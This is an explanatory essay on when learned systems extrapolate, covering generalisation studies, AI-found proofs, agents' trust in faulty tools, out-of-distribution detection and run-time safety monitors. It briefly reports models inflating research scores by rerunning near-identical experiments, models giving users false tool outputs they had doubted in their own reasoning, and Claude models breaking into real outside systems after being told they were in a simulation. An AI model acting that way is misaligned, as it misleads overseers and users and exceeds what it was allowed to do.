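Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is largely pattern matching that breaks down outside the training distribution, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Two operations make only four ordered pairs, so a model trained on three of them can memorise each pair as a separate task, and training does little to make it learn the operations as interchangeable parts. The models also quickly learned the missing combination when the researchers continued training with it in about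 one of every 6,700 examples.

They also prove a version of the usual bound based on the distance between the training and test distributions. If the loss never exceeds B, the distance adds at most 2B to the bound, and it adds the full 2B whenever the two distributions have no inputs in common. The bound is then at least twice the largest possible loss, so it allows anything from complete failure to perfect extrapolation. It also doesn't distinguish a new combination from a new operation, because the distance is the same for both.

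### Longer inputs

In another test by Zhao and colleagues, models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five. They tended to add or remove letters until the solution matched the training length, much as a controller clips a reading to the edge of its table.

Transformers generalise to longer inputs much better on some tasks than on others. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers to recognise patterns in strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The models generalised when the pattern could be expressed in C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting symbols and comparing the counts. They consistently failed on other patterns, even in the best training run for each. A C-RASP program can check that every *a* comes before every *b*, but not whether the number of 1s is even,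 an answer that flips whenever any single symbol changes. Raising the number of examples from 10,000 to 100,000 didn't change the results, much as extra points between −3 and 3 didn't help a ReLU network predict x² outside that range.

A model can also solve longer problems than those it was trained on by writing out smaller steps. *The Imitation Game* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on solutions written in the style of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. A long problem then becomes many repetitions of a step the model saw in training. After training on short problems in 18 tasks, the model generalised strongly to medium and long ones, although success required only that accuracy not drop sharply.

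### Practising with answers that a program can check

Zhao's models learned by imitating correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model instead generates its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) found that reinforcement learning worked better than imitation on several tests of new combinations. Models that learned by imitation tended to fall back on combinations that were common in training, as Zhao's did.

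*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 12, 4 and 7 can make 10 as 12/4 + 7. The training puzzles had three or four numbers. The model then solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles and about 40% of six-number puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was right, so if all the six-number puzzles were equally hard, each attempt at one succeeded only 1.6% of the time.

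The researchers also removed every puzzle with the pattern A/B + C from training, along with its four-number extensions such as A/B + C + D. Models learned to solve these too, starting with the three-number pattern. This is a counterexample to the idea that language models can't form new combinations. Training also included many more combinations than Zhao's four.

New combinations differ in difficulty. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes problems that require a longer chain of steps, switching between skills, or using a result from a much earlier step. A model may handle one type but not the others.

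### Why small models may be a poor guide

The models Zhao's team trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers also fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by training them further on the letter problems, and found similar trends. These results are some evidence that size alone doesn't solve the problem, but the study left out much of what the strongest models have, including long training by reinforcement learning and the use of tools. A model that can run a program doesn't need to generalise to 20-digit sums, because the program's rules for addition work at any length.

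Earlier training on broad data can also help a model with tasks that look unrelated to that data. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) fine-tuned versions of SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model, saved at different points in its training on ordinary text and code. It fine-tuned each version on artificial tasks, then tested it on longer inputs. Versions saved later in training generalised better. A model trained from scratch on letter strings doesn't get this benefit.

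But larger models and more training don't always improve extrapolation. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) studied models that read a text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size. When the training texts were too short, predictions became much worse on text beyond the training length, and larger models needed longer training texts to avoid this. One 85-million-parameter model trained on stretches of 1,024 tokens failed on longer texts only after it had been trained on more than about 13 billion tokens in total.

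### New proofs in mathematics

Testing a model on an open problem avoids the risk of leaked answers, because nobody has published a solution for the model to copy. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "a or b or not c", holds. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all soon becomes impossible as n grows. The hypothesis stated that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

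In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm takes about

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant, apart from a much smaller factor. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c. OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. An internal Claude model found another refutation, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents and which also has a Lean version. Mathematicians soon posted simpler proofs.

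On 2 December, Anthropic posted a proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that the answer is a counterexample and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

These results show that language models can do more than repeat or lightly edit solutions from their training data. They are weaker evidence that models can come up with new operations. Every proof consists of steps that the rules of logic allow, and many of the steps and techniques may be familiar, so a new proof can be a very long new combination of them. The companies have not disclosed the training data, so nobody outside them can work out how much of each proof was more than a new combination of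 familiar steps.

Fortnow's predictions show how hard it is to set a limit on what models can do. In 2022 he wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, such as adding up a large collection of numbers. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits he failed to imagine that models would be finding proofs within five years. He still expects that AI won't invent on its own the techniques needed to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he explains that proving P and NP differ means ruling out every possible efficient algorithm, and that nobody has a good approach to that.

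A reader named Patrick replied that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, must once have looked just as hopeless, because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. People eventually proved it with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler proposed it. Patrick added that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. His reply is a reason to be less confident than Fortnow about a whole lifetime, but it doesn't show that today's models can invent such techniques.

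### Search and exact checking

Published proofs usually leave out the failed attempts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, but the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). That implies it received more than 3,700. Anthropic reports that in an earlier project on the Riemann zeta function, Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In a second session, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, ran thousands of numerical checks and found a new lower bound.

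Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, independently of the others. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The researchers can use a proof checker to find that proof and discard the rest. Without one, they would have 5,000 manuscripts, about five of them correct, and no quick way to tell which. The problem is worse for an engine controller at −60 °C, because it has to inject some amount of fuel without testing the alternatives first.

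A model that proves a hard theorem once in 1,000 attempts can extrapolate, even if it is too unreliable to use without a checker. A checker searching through random text would practically never find such a proof, however long it ran, so the model must give far more probability to correct unfamiliar arguments than chance would.

A proof can also establish facts that no collection of examples could. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That is far more than any computer could store, so timing the algorithm on real inputs would never show the improvement. The proof covers inputs of every size because it is based on the algorithm's definition, much as verification of the ACAS Xu networks is based on their formulas.

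People still have to interpret the results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a form of "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

### Inventing a training method

Progress is harder to check in machine-learning research, where a result is usually a noisy score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, which asked models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The researchers chose it because its paper was too recent for the first two models tested to have seen it. Each of those models got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

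The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method, after an adjustment for its slower training, and seemed to copy earlier techniques. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Repeated attempts are useful in mathematics because a checker rejects every false proof, but with a noisy score they can lead to selecting a useless method that scored well by chance.

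The low scores on this test must partly reflect difficulty in carrying out an idea, even a known one, and not just in extrapolating. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read the SDPO paper in training but still fell short of its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several poor experiments. The test also covers only one target method, which is a small sample. But the contrast with mathematics fits the observation in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that agents have made progress mainly on tasks where success is easy to verify.

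### Implausible readings from tools

Language models increasingly work as agents, which means that they call tools such as search engines and act on the results. A false tool output puts an agent in the position of a controller with a broken sensor. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models false outputs and counted how often the falsehood reached the final answer:

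| Tool | False output | Used in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible but wrong | 68.0% |
| Web search | Invented name or implausible number | 36.9% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% |
| Calculation by running code | Off by 1–100% | 35.5% |
| Calculation by running code | Off by 101–10,000% | 24.5% |

One of the unrelated answers gave "11" as the chancellor of Germany. The models usually avoided such answers, as a range check would, but were much worse at avoiding wrong answers of the right type. Trusting a search result is often sensible because facts may have changed since training, but it is harder to justify when the fact can't change. Without a search, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading false search results.

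The calculation errors could be very large. A 5,000% error turns a correct result of 1,000 into either 51,000 or about 20, and half of the false results also had the wrong sign. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the problems without a tool but used 54.7% of the results that were off by more than 100%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was about as good at the arithmetic, used 0.7% of them. This suggests that rejecting a bad reading is partly a separate skill from knowing the right answer.

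Some models questioned the tool's output in their written reasoning, and sometimes even stated the correct value there, but still gave the user the false one, rarely with a warning. Telling models to verify tool outputs made them use false ones less often for all three types of tool tested, the third being another language model that summarised documents. In a smaller search test of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the models still accepted plausible false answers about half the time.

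*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested how four agents recover when a tool breaks during a longer task. Over 2,100 runs with faults, the agents recovered and finished correctly in 19–68% of cases, depending on the agent. In 6–26%, they stated a wrong answer as fact. Tools that returned only part of the data were the most dangerous, leading to confident wrong answers in up to 38% of runs. When a tool refused access outright, the agents tended to report failure. Like the fault current from an industrial sensor, an outright refusal can't be mistaken for a measurement.

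*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given misleading tool feedback could do worse than otherwise identical agents given none. The agents that did worse would have been better off ignoring the tool, just as a controller is better off using a standard value of 80 °C than a reading of −60 °C from a broken wire.

Models seem especially likely to miss readings that are implausible only in combination. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a location record placed a pedestrian at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes, which requires averaging at least 42 km/h. None of eleven models challenged the record. Some ran a verification tool that checked only the times, then reported full confidence. Others suggested that the person was "likely in transit", which would be reasonable for someone in a car. An engineer could catch the error by dividing the distance by the time and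 comparing the result with a maximum speed for pedestrians. This single case doesn't give a general failure rate.

Models can also dismiss true evidence when it conflicts with what they have been told. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that Claude models broke into real outside systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation. The models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

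## Can a learned system tell that an input is unlike its training data?

A learned system can often recognise an input that differs greatly from its training data. Small differences are much harder to detect, and no test can catch every kind of unfamiliar input without some assumption about what those inputs look like.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector consists of a score for how familiar an input looks and a threshold at which the system raises an alarm. Some scores use only the input and the training data, while others use numbers that a trained network computes from the input.

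### Boxes, hulls and leverage

Chemists use models that predict a molecule's properties, such as its toxicity, from numbers describing its structure. They call the set of molecules for which a model should be reliable its applicability domain. The simplest is a box that runs from the lowest to the highest training value of each variable, which is equivalent to range checks with limits taken from the data. The convex hull of the training data is a tighter boundary because it excludes some unusual combinations of values that the box allows.

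Leverage, which comes from linear regression, measures how far an input is from the centre of the training data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x is the list of the input's values, and X is a table with one row for each training example. Both x and X give each value as its difference from that variable's training average.

Suppose there are 100 engine recordings of throttle opening and airflow. Both variables are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The formula then becomes

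h = (x₁² − 1.9x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 9.75

A wide-open throttle with plenty of air, (2, 2), has a leverage of 0.04. A wide-open throttle with very little air, (2, −2), has a leverage of 1.6. The box accepts both points if each variable ranged from −2 to 2 in training. A common rule flags any point whose leverage is more than three times the average for the training examples. That average is the number of variables divided by the number of examples, here 0.02, so the rule accepts the first point and flags the second.

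In linear regression, if the true relationship is linear and the noise has variance σ², errors in the fitted slopes contribute σ²h to the variance of a prediction at an input with leverage h. But leverage doesn't show whether the relationship bends beyond the data, and it doesn't detect gaps within the data. If the training points form a ring, for example, the empty centre has a leverage of zero, the lowest possible value.

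None of these tests works well on raw pixels. Nearly every new image lies outside the hull, and shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values. Detectors for images therefore usually rely on what a trained network computes.

### From a score to an alarm

The simplest score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is a classifier's confidence, the largest of its softmax probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating an input as unfamiliar when this number is low. The raw number is misleading, since their handwritten-digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise. But its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so a threshold could separate many of the digits from the noise.

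A designer who has no unfamiliar examples can set the threshold using familiar inputs held back from training, usually at the value that accepts 95% of them. Researchers then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that this threshold accepts, called the false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95. Familiar inputs count as positives here, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector misses.

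Another common measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Suppose its unfamiliarity scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones. The AUROC is 92%, but the FPR95 is 36%, meaning that a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts 36% of unfamiliar ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a million inputs produce about 640 correct alarms, 360 misses and 50,000 false alarms at that threshold, so only about one alarm in 80 is correct.

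A model's confidence is most useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs when they differ obviously from its training data. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, the confidence of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles distinguished such photographs from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. For the digit classifier tested on printed letters, the AUROC was 85%. For a program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, it was 80% on tweets but only 61% on blog posts, which are closer to newspaper text.

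*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes confidence as a baseline that is still hard to beat.

### Energy, distance and disagreement

Softmax discards some information. A network that gives three classes the scores 10, 5 and 5 has a confidence of 98.7%, and so does one that gives them 5, 0 and 0, because softmax depends only on the differences. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the energy instead:

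E(x) = −log Σ exp(fₖ)

The two sets of scores have energies of −10.0 and −5.0. Lower energy suggests a familiar input, so the second looks less familiar. In one of Liu's real examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 was almost equally confident about a CIFAR-10 photograph (100%) and a house number (99%), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Across six sets of unfamiliar images, replacing confidence with energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, and AUROC fell for images of textures. The usual training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for an input changes its energy but not the loss. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that energy is theoretically aligned with the density of the training data. Energy also doesn't solve the problem of high confidence far from the data. If the highest score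 keeps rising there, the energy keeps falling and the input looks increasingly familiar.

Another family of detectors measures distance in feature space. The features are the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = minimum over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

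Here z is the input's features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how the features vary together within classes. With a single class, the distance is the leverage multiplied by the number of examples, so the two engine readings above would have distances of about 4 and 160. Someone who knows the network and the detector can try to exploit the formula. The same paper describes images that look like random noise but were optimised to have features close to a class average, and the classifier assigned them to that class.

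Disagreement among several trained networks can also serve as a score:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. If one network gives two classes 90% and 10% and another gives them 10% and 90%, the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both give 50% and 50%, the disagreement is zero, because the predictions are the same even though both are uncertain.

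Networks can also agree on unfamiliar inputs, as the ReLU networks did when they all continued x² along nearly the same line. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that more training data can make this worse. More data leave fewer plausible settings for a network's weights, so the networks disagree less, even on inputs that are still unfamiliar. When the researchers tested a related method on three classes of image, its detection worsened as the training set grew, approaching that of a single network.

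### High density in unfamiliar images

Since an OOD input is defined as one with very low density, a more direct approach is to train a model to estimate the density p(x) of the training data and use −log p(x) as the score. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can fail completely.

"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports that a density model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN than to new CIFAR-10 images. The paper measures likelihood in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. House numbers averaged 2.39 bits and new CIFAR-10 images 3.46. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the typical house number had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as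 high as the typical new CIFAR-10 image.

The same happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of density model. Averaging five models made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood, so the effect works in only one direction.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the asymmetry by how much pixel values vary. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they sit near the middle of the distribution, where density is high. Their calculation is approximate and covers only one version of Glow, but it correctly predicts that making images greyer raises their likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

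In data with thousands of dimensions, probability density can be highest where data practically never occur. Suppose 3,072 values each follow an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density peaks where every value is 0, at about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical point, but almost every draw lies about 55 units from that peak.

One remedy is to check whether an input's distance from the centre is typical, which would reject the point where every value is 0. But Li and colleagues point out that a check on the average of the values would accept that point as typical. The designer has to choose what to measure based on which unfamiliar inputs matter.

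Density also depends on the scale used for the readings. If airflow readings are spread evenly from 1 to 100 grams per second, the density is the same throughout that range. If the designer converts the readings to logarithms, the density at 100 becomes 100 times the density at 1, although the engine and the recordings are the same.

Even a perfect density model isn't necessarily the best detector. In the bell-curve example above, let the input itself be the score, so that familiar inputs centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. The true density of familiar inputs treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, and using it gives an AUROC of 86%. Simply treating higher values as less familiar gives 92%. Li and colleagues use this pair of distributions to argue that the useful quantity is a ratio:

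p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

The ratio doesn't depend on the units, but calculating it requires knowing something about the unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes a practical version that compares the density model with a second one trained on background patterns. This version separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better, but the designer has to work out what counts as background.

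### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that detectors based on classifiers measure the wrong thing. Distance in feature space shows whether an input's features are unusual, and low confidence shows that its label is uncertain, but neither shows whether the input came from the training distribution. For example, a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs needs only the features that separate the two. An aeroplane may happen to have some of those features, and training does not require the classifier to learn what makes aeroplanes different.

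In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of new images correctly. When it was tested on dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

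Larger networks had similar problems. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against three sets of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the confidence score also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average. The energy score and two similar scores accepted over 60%. On pictures of striped textures, all of these scores did about as well as guessing.

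A detector can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a computer and a cup, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of new classes, the AUROC fell to about 60%.

Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector couldn't do. The classifier still couldn't completely separate the harder sets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features, but that claim is too strong because their classifier could draw only a flat boundary, and a curved one might have done better.

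Their other finding about features is more convincing. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set made detection worse for others. The features contained some of the information needed for detection, but choosing the right combinations required seeing the unfamiliar images first.

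### What theory allows

Mathematical results support the same conclusion. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no single method can approach the best possible performance for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, however many familiar examples it is given. One obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap. If the same input can come from either, the best decision depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive, which can't be learned from the training data.

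Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but there are far more possible images than any training set could cover. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector, and they identify narrower conditions under which detection is possible.

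*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result and adds to the positive ones. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap but nothing else is assumed, every method fails in some cases, even with no fixed limit on the number of examples it may use. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps that could contain either familiar or unfamiliar inputs.

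A system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they are always more than some known distance from any familiar one. It can then accept every input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. Suppose familiar coolant temperatures run from −20 to 110 °C, and unfamiliar ones are always more than 5 °C away from any familiar one. Thirteen well-placed examples cover the range. With ten such variables that can take any combination of values, a grid of the same spacing needs 13¹⁰ examples, or about 140 billion. Real data usually occupy a small part of that space, which makes the task easier.

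Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and the standard tests have helpful properties of this kind. If so, good results on those tests won't necessarily carry over to inputs without those properties.

### Larger models and expected surprises

Detection has improved with larger models. In Li's tests on new classes of photograph, ResNet-50, a standard network, wrongly accepted 77–82% of the unfamiliar images as familiar, depending on the detection score used. The largest model, pretrained on images from across the internet, still accepted 45–56%. On textures, the error rate was 52–66% for ResNet-50 and 33–48% for the largest model.

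Some models may also score high because the test images weren't really unfamiliar to them. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose suddenly for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the test's "new" classes came.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detect unfamiliar inputs using the average gap between a network's highest class score and the others. Softmax confidence is close to 100% whether the gap is 10 or 20, but this method preserves the difference. They report better results than earlier detection methods in several settings. They also prove an advantage over softmax confidence, but only when the class scores are first divided by a number greater than 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes that number is 1,998, whereas the ordinary softmax formula divides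 by 1, so the proof has little bearing on normal use.

The largest gains come from training on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network further, using a huge collection of web images as the unfamiliar examples. This lowered the energy of familiar images and raised the energy of unfamiliar ones, and the average FPR95 fell from 33% to 3.3%. The web collection was so varied that it probably included pictures similar to those in the tests, so this result shows what is possible when a designer has a good idea of which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

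Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in that class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Valdenegro-Toro recommends training on out-of-distribution data only where those data are well known and expected.

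That condition is realistic in some jobs. A factory can photograph its products through a dirty lens or under a failed lamp, and train a detector on the photos. The detector then has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a rule written for a known fault.

### Compared with a range check

Toyota's lower limit of −50 °C for coolant reflects an engineer's judgement about which readings to trust. A detector's 95% threshold instead means that the detector will reject 5% of familiar inputs. The threshold doesn't indicate how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch, or how likely a rejected input is to be false.

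A 5% rate of false alarms is also far too high for many controllers. At two readings a second, it would produce about six false alarms a minute. Accepting 99.99% of familiar readings would reduce this to about one every 83 minutes, but in the bell-curve example the detector would then miss 96% of unfamiliar inputs. An engine's range check avoids this trade-off for a broken wire because the break produces a voltage so far from normal.

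Suppose an engine controller has a detector trained on its recordings of temperature, throttle and airflow, with −20 °C the coldest, and an image classifier has one trained on photographs of animals. A good detector would probably give these results:

| Input | Range check | OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| −60 °C from a broken wire | Rejects | Flags |
| Coolant really at −60 °C | Rejects | Flags |
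| Coolant really at −45 °C | Accepts | Flags |
| Full throttle with very little air | Accepts | Flags |
| Chest X-ray sent to the animal classifier | Accepts | May flag |
| Normal readings with high-ethanol fuel | Accepts | Accepts |

The detector catches more kinds of unusual input than the range check does, but neither can distinguish a broken wire from real cold, and the detector misses the change of fuel.

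If a detector flags an input as unfamiliar, that doesn't mean the model's answer would be wrong, since models sometimes extrapolate correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore treat detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate tasks.

Li and colleagues took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on sentence pairs from image captions. At the usual threshold, the detectors accepted 95–96% of these unfamiliar pairs, which is no better than chance. But the task was the same, so the model may have judged many of the pairs correctly, and rejecting them could have made the system less useful.

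Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs can reduce its accuracy on inputs it could otherwise have handled. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, it became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar objects in corrupted images or in photographs from other collections. Before choosing how to train the network, a designer therefore has to decide whether it should flag such images or classify them.

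## How are fixed checks and learned models combined?

Engineers usually surround a learned model with fixed checks. Some test its inputs, and others limit its output or monitor the results. If a check fails, a simpler controller takes over. This protects the system only if the checks don't all miss the same errors and the simpler controller is safe to use at that moment.

### From the sensor to the actuator

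Suppose a network sets the fuel multiplier in the earlier engine example. The multiplier should be about 1.0 for a warm engine and 1.5 at −30 °C. Range checks, plausibility checks and perhaps an OOD detector first test the coolant reading. The network then calculates a multiplier, which the controller accepts only if it lies between, say, 0.9 and 1.6. A monitor tracks the oxygen in the exhaust, which shows whether the engine received too much or too little fuel for its air. If any check fails, the controller uses a look-up table instead of the network.

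| Layer | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks | −60 °C from a broken wire | Normal readings with high-ethanol fuel |
| Disagreement among several networks | An input on which their answers differ | An input on which they share the same wrong answer |
| Output limits | A multiplier of 4 | A multiplier of 1.5 on a warm engine |
| Exhaust monitor | Too little fuel, whatever the cause | A bad cold start, before the oxygen sensor has warmed up |

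The output limits must allow 1.5 because a very cold engine needs it. An engineer could make the limits depend on the coolant temperature, but then a false reading would make the limits wrong too. The exhaust monitor is the only layer here that can detect the change of fuel, because it measures the result instead of the input.

The look-up table reduces the harm from errors but doesn't catch them. It helps only if it suits the situation, and the shutdown on the first Ariane 5 did not suit its situation.

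### Taking over while recovery is still possible

An exhaust monitor can react after a mistake, but a monitor that keeps a car from hitting a wall has to act while the car can still avoid it. Run-time assurance is a way to intervene in time without proving anything about the learned model. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks each command from the main controller and switches to a simple backup controller before the system reaches a state from which the backup can't recover.

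A state is recoverable if the backup, starting there, can keep the system safe from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give this switching rule, where x is the current state, u is the main controller's command and F predicts the next state:

if F(x, u) is recoverable, apply u; otherwise, apply the backup's command

A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, because each accepted command leads to another recoverable state and the backup keeps the system recoverable by definition.

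For a car at distance d from a wall, moving at speed v with brakes that slow it at a rate a, a state is recoverable if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance left:

v² / 2a ≤ d

Suppose the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² and the monitor checks ten times a second. The car is 45 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and a faulty network keeps accelerating it at 2 m/s².

| Distance and speed now | After 0.1 s more of acceleration | Stopping distance then | Decision |
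|---|---|---|---|
| 45.0 m, 20.0 m/s | 43.0 m, 20.2 m/s | 40.8 m | Accept |
| 43.0 m, 20.2 m/s | 41.0 m, 20.4 m/s | 41.6 m | Brake |

The car stops 2.2 metres from the wall. If the monitor had checked only the current state, it would have accepted the second command too, and the car would have braked a tenth of a second later and hit the wall at 2.6 m/s. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes another common solution, which is to check the current state but shrink the recoverable region by the most the state can change in one time step.

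The monitor works without checking whether the network's input resembled its training data. Even if the network misclassified a mural on the wall as open road, the car would still stop. This avoids much of the difficulty of detecting OOD inputs, at least where engineers can calculate the consequences of a command.

The guarantee still depends on an accurate distance reading, an accurate estimate of braking strength and a working backup. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the same car would hit the wall at about 12 m/s. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the backup and the switching logic must run correctly. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the monitor's own inputs are reasonable and that its components are still sending signals.

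For most machines, no short formula describes the recoverable region. Engineers can calculate a region in advance, which makes the check fast but usually leaves out some recoverable states. They can also have the monitor simulate the backup's response at every step, which takes more computing time and depends on an accurate simulation.

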